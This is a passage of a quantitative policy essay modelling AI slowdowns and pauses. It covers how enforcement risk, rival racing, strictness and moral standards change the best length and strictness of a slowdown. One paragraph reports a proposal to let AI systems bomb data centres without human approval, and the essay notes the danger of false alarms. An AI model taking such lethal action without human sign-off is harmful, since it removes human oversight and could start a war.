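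If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, which is lower than in Gan's main scenario, the threat is credible from the start. But safety is also worth less to each government, so cooperation lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. Lower AI risk therefore doesn't necessarily make an agreement easier to keep.

### Slowing down while a rival races

Some of the domestic rules that reduce risk in Gan's 18-month model increase it once he adds a rival that doesn't slow down. The next table compares the two results under the assumption that the danger ends when one country finishes. The last column shows how much of the global risk comes from the follower's AI.

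| Leader's policy | Risk, ignoring the rival | Global risk, rival racing | Part from the rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 75% | 80% | 13 points |
| One-year pause with safety research | 20% | 29% | 10 points |
| Safety floor | 46% | 57% | 16 points |
| One-year pause, all computing power for customers | 63% | 71% | 18 points |
| Model lag | 68% | 87% | 36 points |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 97% | 47 points |

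The ceiling and the lag slow the leader mainly in the last few months, when its models are most dangerous. The follower nearly catches up while the leader waits, then runs equally capable systems with less safety knowledge. The leader's contribution falls from 67 points at full speed to 49 under the ceiling, but the follower's grows by more.

Compute floors spread the delay over the whole period, so the follower has less chance to catch up near the end. With 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, the global risk is 41%. If the capability share is cut to 0.85%, the lowest that keeps the leader ahead, development takes 47 months and the global risk rises to 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

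In Gan's model, Lifland's fallback of developing as slowly as possible without losing to China is far from the safest option. Lifland would also try to slow China down, which helps in the model. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance by protecting algorithms better, lets the leader pause about three months longer and lowers the global risk from 29% to 18%.

In the shared formula, risk from a rival behaves more like a, the constant added to transition risk, than like the multiplier k. An American pause gives American researchers time to make their own systems safer, but it doesn't make a Chinese launch safer unless China uses the results. The term a also tends to grow with the length of the slowdown, because the rival has longer to build something dangerous.

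### A hazard that rises with the age of the pause

Gan's game produces a date after which an agreement is no longer worthwhile, not a yearly chance of catastrophe, so a modeller who wants to use it in the formula has to decide how its results affect e. The monitoring needed for deterrence rises from 0.032 to 0.067 over two years, or about 45% a year. If every inspection carries the same small risk of a dangerous confrontation, e grows at that rate too. If governments instead keep monitoring at its original level, a secret project's chance of success rises from 68% to 76% after one year and 83% after two. Cheating also becomes worthwhile, so governments are more likely to try it.

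*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* likewise gives the growing risk of a secret defector as an argument against a complete and permanent pause. The simplest way to represent such a risk is a straight line, with e = e₀ + e₁·t. The total enforcement hazard after t years is then e₀·t + e₁·t²/2, and

V(t) = e^(−(b + e₀)t − e₁t²/2) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

The table applies this to the shared example (p0 = 20%, r = 0.1, b = 0.1% a year), with an enforcement hazard that starts at 0.1% a year in every row. In the last row, the hazard grows by 45% a year instead of linearly.

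| How the enforcement hazard changes | Best length of slowdown | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 0.1% a year | 23.2 years | 93.6% |
| Rises by 0.02 points a year | 14.5 years | 90.7% |
| Rises by 0.1 points a year | 7.9 years | 86.7% |
| Grows by 45% a year | 6.4 years | 86.6% |

If the hazard rises by 0.1 points a year, the best slowdown is about two thirds shorter. A planner who measured the hazard in the first year, assumed it would stay constant and waited 23 years would have a 71.5% chance of survival, which is lower than if they had launched at once.

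Whether to continue the pause depends on the risk of the next year, not the average risk over the whole pause. In the third row, e averages 0.5% a year over 7.9 years, but by year eight it has reached 0.9%. Together with the background hazard, that cancels out what another year of safety work would gain. A constant 0.5% would justify waiting 12.6 years, so using the average would make the pause too long.

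A hazard can also fall as a pause ages, however. Discovering a secret project doesn't kill anyone by itself. It may end the agreement, after which the world launches AI with whatever safety knowledge it has. Suppose the agreement has a yearly chance c of ending this way, and the resulting rush multiplies the current transition risk, p, by k. When the planner decides whether to wait another year, this has the same effect as an enforcement hazard of

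e = c · (k − 1) · p/(1 − p)

At the start of the shared example, c = 0.8% and k = 1.5 give an e of 0.1% a year. After ten years of safety work, p has fallen to 7.4%, and the same c and k give an e of only 0.03%. For e to reach the 1.1% that the third row assumes by then, c would have to rise to 6.9% and k to 3. The planners' forecast of collapse implies a c of 6.9%, and a k of 3 is plausible if an intelligence explosion would be hundreds of times faster by 2040. A modeller who expects neither change should not assume that e rises steeply just because monitoring gets harder.

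### Inspection, war and the meaning of a breakout

Gan counts only the money and other resources that monitoring uses, but inspectors may also learn things that help their own side. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off between transparency and security among the main difficulties of verifying an AI agreement. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A* estimates that publishing all research would make 38% of progress available to secret projects, compared with 7% if auditors worked in long-term isolation with little outside communication. In Gan's terms, openness can reduce the resources that monitoring needs, but it can also increase diffusion, which shortens the time that inspectors have.

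Gan's game leaves out war, which a modeller could enter as a one-time shock. A government that catches its rival cheating just restarts its own programme. Under Plan A, that government is supposed to destroy the rival's data centres, knowing that it will lose its own. Forethought doubts that China would do this if the United States cheated, because both economies would suffer enormous damage and China would still be behind. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval once they detect a violation. Gan's model also leaves out false alarms, and with an automatic response like this, a single one could start the war that the agreement was meant to prevent.

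The month 18.9 date also depends on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by passing the leader's frozen systems. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does pass them, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, this follower has little to gain from cheating, and its shrinking catch-up time doesn't threaten the agreement.

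No evidence supports the payoffs either, as Gan acknowledges, and small changes in them can have large effects. If the leader expected to win 60% of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating and the agreement would last only until month 2.9. Gan also solves the game for one review date at a time. He notes that governments that expected to keep renewing the agreement might have more reason to comply, while secret monitoring and new investment in chips could make cooperation harder.

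## One slowdown counted three ways: the best length and the best strictness

A government that has fixed the length and terms of a slowdown in advance mostly needs to know the total risk of enforcing it. How that risk enters the model matters much more if the government still has to choose the length or strictness, or may later be asked for an extension.

To compare the three entries fairly, suppose that enforcing a ten-year slowdown in the shared example (p0 = 20%, r = 0.1, b = 0.1% a year) lowers the chance of survival by a twentieth, from 91.7% to 87.1%. A modeller could enter this loss as a shock of 5%, an annual hazard of 0.51% or a resumption penalty of 1.63. The table shows the chance of survival for slowdowns of other lengths, with each entry held fixed. Launching at once gives an 80% chance of survival.

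| Length of slowdown | One-time shock (s = 5%) | Annual hazard (e = 0.51%) | Resumption penalty (k = 1.63) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 77.7% | 81.4% | 70.4% |
| 10 years | 87.1% | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| 30 years | 91.3% | 82.4% | 95.5% |
| Best length | 30.1 years | 12.4 years | 34.9 years |
| Survival at the best length | 91.3% | 87.3% | 95.6% |

Compared with having no enforcement risk, the shock leaves the best length unchanged, the annual hazard cuts it by more than half, and the fixed penalty adds almost five years. A one-year slowdown is worthwhile only if the risk is annual. At thirty years, the annual hazard is the worst of the three.

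### When only the total matters

For a fixed length, a shock and an annual hazard are interchangeable if 1 − s = e^(−et), because only the total hazard affects the chance of survival. They are nearly interchangeable on the person-affecting standard too. A war in the first year takes more ordinary life from people than a war in the ninth, but for a ten-year slowdown with a 5% risk, switching between a shock and an annual hazard changes life expectancy by less than three months out of about 970 years.

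The resumption penalty is less interchangeable with the others. If safety research turned out to be half as fast, the 5% shock would subtract 4.3 percentage points over ten years, while the penalty of 1.63 would subtract 7.6, because the penalty multiplies the remaining AI risk, which would be larger.

A planner comparing the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A with no pause could enter a 5% risk of war either way, as long as the pause ends on schedule. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. With the shared inputs, the transition risk after five years is 12.1%, and another year of safety work would improve the chance of a good launch by 1.3%.

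When the pause began, all three forecasts gave the same total risk of 5%, but they lead to different decisions about when to end it. If all the risk came as a shock at the start, the planner should extend the pause by 25 years. If it was spread evenly, at 1.03% a year, the extension should last less than two years. If the hazard started at zero and rose steadily, as it might under an agreement that gets harder to enforce, it would have reached 2.1% a year by the end of the fifth year, and the pause should already have ended.

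### Choosing how strict to be

So far, every slowdown has stopped frontier development completely. Let strictness, c, be the share of frontier development that a slowdown stops, from 0 to 1. Assume that safety progress is proportional to strictness, so that r becomes r·c, and that the enforcement hazard grows with its square. The first restrictions apply to a few huge data centres, while the last would have to reach small clusters and individual researchers, so each step is harder to enforce than the one before. Both assumptions are illustrative. With an annual hazard, the chance of survival is

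V = e^(−(b + e·c²)t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·c·t))

Safety progress depends only on the product c·t, which can be called u. Four years at half strictness achieve as much as two years at full strictness. Since t = u/c, the total hazard on the way to a given u is

(b/c + e·c) · u

The first term falls as c rises, because a stricter slowdown finishes sooner and leaves less time for background dangers. The second term rises, because enforcement becomes more dangerous faster than it saves time. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

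c* = √(b/e)

or full strictness if e is no larger than b. At e = 1% a year, the best strictness is 0.32, held for 38 years, with a survival chance of 87.1%. At full strictness, the best slowdown lasts seven years and gives 83.4%. The gentler policy does about a third as much safety work each year at a tenth of the enforcement hazard. In general, governments should tighten the rules until enforcement adds as much risk each year as the background dangers do. The initial AI risk and the speed of safety research affect how long to hold the slowdown but not how strict to make it.

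With a one-time shock of 5%·c², the best strictness is about 0.63, held for 40 years, which gives a 92.7% chance of survival. A strict slowdown still saves time, and its extra enforcement risk no longer recurs every year, so the best strictness is higher than with an annual hazard. Any strictness between 0.5 and 0.8 comes within 0.4 percentage points of this chance of survival. If the shock at full strictness is below about 1.5%, full strictness is best.

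With a resumption factor of 1 + 0.5·c², full strictness is still best. The slowdown lasts 34 years and gives a 95.7% chance of survival. Halving the strictness would lower the factor from 1.5 to 1.125, but it would also halve the speed of the safety work that reduces the risk the factor multiplies. The best slowdown would then last 49 years and give a 93.4% chance of survival.

These results assume that governments can choose the length too. If the length is fixed, the best strictness can be very different:

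| Length of slowdown | Shock of 5%·c² | Annual hazard of 1%·c² | Resumption factor of 1 + 0.5·c² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 0.24 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 years | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 10 years | 0.87 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 30 years | 0.71 | 0.36 | 1 |

In a one-year slowdown, full strictness is best if the risk is counted as an annual hazard, because the hazard has little time to build up. Very mild rules are best if the risk is counted as a shock or a penalty, because either is as large as in a longer slowdown but only a year of safety work offsets it. Over thirty years, the mildest rules are best under the annual hazard. The first two columns almost agree at five years, where 1% a year and a single 5% come to nearly the same total.

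### If risk doesn't grow with the square

Nobody has measured how enforcement risk depends on strictness, so the next table uses other powers in place of the square. The risk at full strictness stays at 1% a year or a one-time 5%.

| Enforcement risk grows with | Annual hazard: best strictness and length | Shock: best strictness and length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c (in proportion) | 1, for 7 years | 0.72, for 37 years |
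| c^1.5 | 0.34, for 27 years | 0.64, for 40 years |
| c² | 0.32, for 38 years | 0.63, for 40 years |
| c³ | 0.37, for 44 years | 0.64, for 40 years |

With an annual hazard, partial strictness can be better only if the risk grows faster than strictness. If the risk grows in proportion, halving the strictness halves the yearly enforcement hazard but doubles the length of the slowdown. Total enforcement risk stays the same and background risk rises, so there is no reason to be lenient. In this example, partial strictness becomes better once the hazard is proportional to strictness raised to a power above 1.1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for the danger of developing technology has a similar turning point, where the exponent ζ equals 1.

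Their formula also implies that a partial slowdown could be worse than either full speed or a full stop, unless safety work makes up for the longer exposure. If ζ is 0.5 and a slowdown reduces development to 68% of full speed, developers take longer to make the same advances, and the total risk from making them rises by 21%. A complete halt is safer than any speed on this measure, because nobody makes the dangerous advances while it lasts.

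### Whether a mild slowdown can last

A more serious problem with holding strictness at 0.32 for 38 years is that 68% of frontier development would continue, and it might produce superintelligence long before the 38 years were over. If full-speed development would take five years to produce it, development at 68% of that speed would take just over seven. The planner could then delay the launch only by making the rules stricter.

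The table adds this limit to the example with an annual hazard of 1%·c². It assumes that a slowdown of strictness c leaves development running at a speed of 1 − c, and that someone launches superintelligence as soon as it can be built.

| Time to superintelligence at full speed | Best strictness | Length of slowdown | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 years or more | 0.32 | 38 years | 87.1% |
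| 5 years | 0.62 | 13 years | 85.5% |
| 18 months | 0.83 | 9 years | 84.3% |

The case for mild rules is therefore much weaker for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. If superintelligence is 18 months away, the best partial slowdown raises the chance of survival by less than one percentage point compared with a complete seven-year halt.

It also matters whether regulators measure strictness by speed or by computing power. In Gan's model of racing companies, halving the share of computing power that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens an 18-month takeoff only to 22.1 months, because the company's total computing power keeps growing. By Gan's formula, cutting the speed by 32% would require cutting the research share from 50% to 13%. Lengthening the takeoff to 69 months, which would be best for the companies jointly, would require a share below 0.1%.

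This weakens the argument for the square. If enforcement risk depends on how much computing power regulators take away from research, most of the risk comes with the first modest reduction in speed, and going from there to a near halt adds little. A strict rule would then be better than a mild one. The square is more plausible if the danger comes mainly from tracking down the last hidden projects.

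### After the slowdown has begun

A shock that the world has already survived is sunk, so no later decision can change it. Suppose a government can hold a ban for only ten years and imposing it carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. It shouldn't impose the ban, because the chance of survival would be 78%, compared with 80% for launching at once. But if it has imposed the ban anyway and the danger has passed, launching straight away still gives 80%, while waiting ten years now gives 91.7%. The government should then keep the ban, even though imposing it was a mistake.

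In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) turn this reasoning into a test of regulation. They call a policy time-consistent if, at every later point, no other way of continuing would be at least as good in every case and better in at least one, treating past payments as sunk. Their regulator doesn't know what a company has learned about a technology's dangers or how far the company's interests differ from society's. The policy that guarantees the best worst-case outcome is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date and responds to new information. In a version with finitely many levels of technology, it is the only time-consistent policy that gives this guarantee.

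That result supports a rule that states in advance how strictness will respond to new evidence, because the regulator would then have no reason to abandon it later. But the result doesn't show that a cap would be safe to enforce. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume an infinite penalty for breaching the cap, so companies always comply and the model includes no enforcement risk.

A shock is sunk only if continuing the slowdown won't cause another one. If a treaty expires after ten years and renewing it means confronting the same holdouts again, the second confrontation is a new risk. By then the transition risk has fallen to 7.4%, and waiting another twenty years justifies a shock risk of at most 4.5%. A government could therefore be right to accept a 5% risk to start the slowdown but refuse the same risk to renew it.

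With an annual hazard, the risk from the years already survived is also sunk, but each further year brings the same risk again. A quiet start therefore doesn't show that the danger has passed. Suppose the evidence initially makes a 5% shock and an annual hazard of 0.51% equally likely. After one year without a catastrophe, the probability that the risk is annual rises slightly, to 51%, because the first year is safer under the annual hazard. After ten such years, it is back to 50%.

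Lesser crises, such as dangerous standoffs, would be more informative. If one crisis in twenty leads to catastrophe, a hazard of 0.5% a year implies a crisis about every ten years. Two or three crises in the first few years would suggest a higher hazard, but with a hazard of 0.5%, a decade without any would still happen 37% of the time.

A resumption penalty can be a reason to stay paused for longer. Suppose a government plans a one-year pause and expects a normal restart, but learns near the end that restarting would multiply the transition risk by 1.5. If it restarts on schedule, the risk is 27.1%, higher than the 20% it faced before pausing. It can't undo the pause, so if the penalty stays fixed, the best plan is to continue for another 33 years. If the penalty is growing faster than safety research reduces the risk, the government should instead resume as soon as it can.

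### When nobody knows which entry is right

Analysts will often have an estimate of the total risk without knowing when it would occur. Suppose a ten-year slowdown has a 5% risk of catastrophic war, and a planner thinks it equally likely that the whole risk comes at the start or that it recurs every year at 0.51%. The best length is 30.1 years under the first forecast and 12.4 years under the second. The planner should choose the length with the highest average chance of survival across the two forecasts, which is 17.7 years, rather than the midpoint of about 21 years.

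The compromise of 17.7 years is shorter than the midpoint because waiting too long is the worse mistake. A planner who waits 30 years when the risk is annual loses 4.9 percentage points compared with the best plan for that case. One who ends the slowdown after 12.4 years when all the risk was at the start loses 2.9 points. The compromise loses about 1.1 points if the risk was all at the start and 0.7 if it was annual. The planner can do better than any fixed date by leaving the decision open, provided that later evidence can show which forecast is right.

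A single slowdown can carry more than one kind of risk. Half of the 5% might come from the shock of the opening confrontation and half from later disputes, which gives s = 2.5% and e = 0.26% a year. If restarting would also multiply the transition risk by 1.2, the best slowdown lasts 19.3 years and gives an 87.8% chance of survival. The annual risk cuts the best length from 30.1 years to 17.5, the resumption penalty adds 1.8 years, and the opening shock doesn't change the best length.

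### Counting the same war twice

A modeller who uses several entries has to divide the risk between them. The total hazard from a shock and an annual hazard together is −ln(1 − s) + e·t, and this should match the original forecast. If someone forecasts a 10% risk of war over ten years and enters all of it both as a shock and as an annual hazard, the model contains a 19% risk. The ten-year slowdown then appears to give a 74.3% chance of survival, which is worse than launching at once. If the war risk is counted only once, the chance of survival is 82.5% and the slowdown is worthwhile.

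A modeller can represent the collapse of an agreement either by raising k to reflect the chance of a disorderly restart or by converting the yearly chance of collapse into an addition to e. Doing both counts the same restart twice. If a dispute might lead either to war or to a rushed launch, both outcomes belong in the model, but their probabilities must not add up to more than that of the dispute.

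Background risk needs the same care. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites an estimate from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. That is 0.001% a year, a hundredth of the background hazard in the shared example. If this estimate is right, including ordinary nuclear risk in e by mistake would hardly change the answer for humanity's long-term survival. An enforcement hazard of 0.5% a year would also look very high, because policing the slowdown would have to add 500 times as much existential risk as nuclear war already poses, though part of that could come from permanent dictatorship or some other disaster. The estimate is much less informative about the risk to people now alive, who could die in a nuclear war that humanity survived.

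### Time scale, moral standard and AI risk

In the main models, a slowdown should end once waiting adds more risk than safety work removes, although Bostrom counts ordinary deaths as part of the risk of waiting and Gan doesn't. An annual hazard adds directly to the risk of waiting, while a resumption penalty affects the comparison by changing the remaining AI risk. A shock affects only the decision to begin a slowdown.

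A slowdown's length matters because it determines how much safety work can be done. For a one-year pause in the shared example, with a shock of 5%·c², the best strictness is only 0.24. But safety research is about ten times as fast in Gan's takeoff model. At that rate, a one-year pause allows ten years' worth of safety work, and the best strictness rises to roughly 0.87. People who expect fast safety progress can therefore support a short, strict pause even if they expect it to be just as dangerous to impose as others do.

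The moral standard can reverse the choice of strictness. On the impersonal standard, with an annual hazard of 1%·c², humanity should accept a long, mild slowdown if it can hold off the launch. People now alive may die of ordinary causes during each year of waiting, so a quick finish to the slowdown is better for them. With an initial AI risk of 50% and r = 0.1, they do best with full strictness unless the enforcement hazard exceeds about 2.4% a year. At 1% a year, their best option is a complete halt of less than seven years.

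The assumed AI risk affects whether to slow down more than how strictly to do it. When a 5% shock grows with the square of strictness, the best strictness is 0.43 at an initial AI risk of 5%, 0.63 at 20% and 0.70 at 50%. With an annual hazard of 1%·c², the best strictness is 0.32 at any AI risk that justifies a slowdown. A complete halt is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above 9.9%, but a mild slowdown is worthwhile above 5.9%. At an AI risk of 8%, an immediate halt therefore lowers the chance of survival, while a mild slowdown raises it from 92% to 92.3%.
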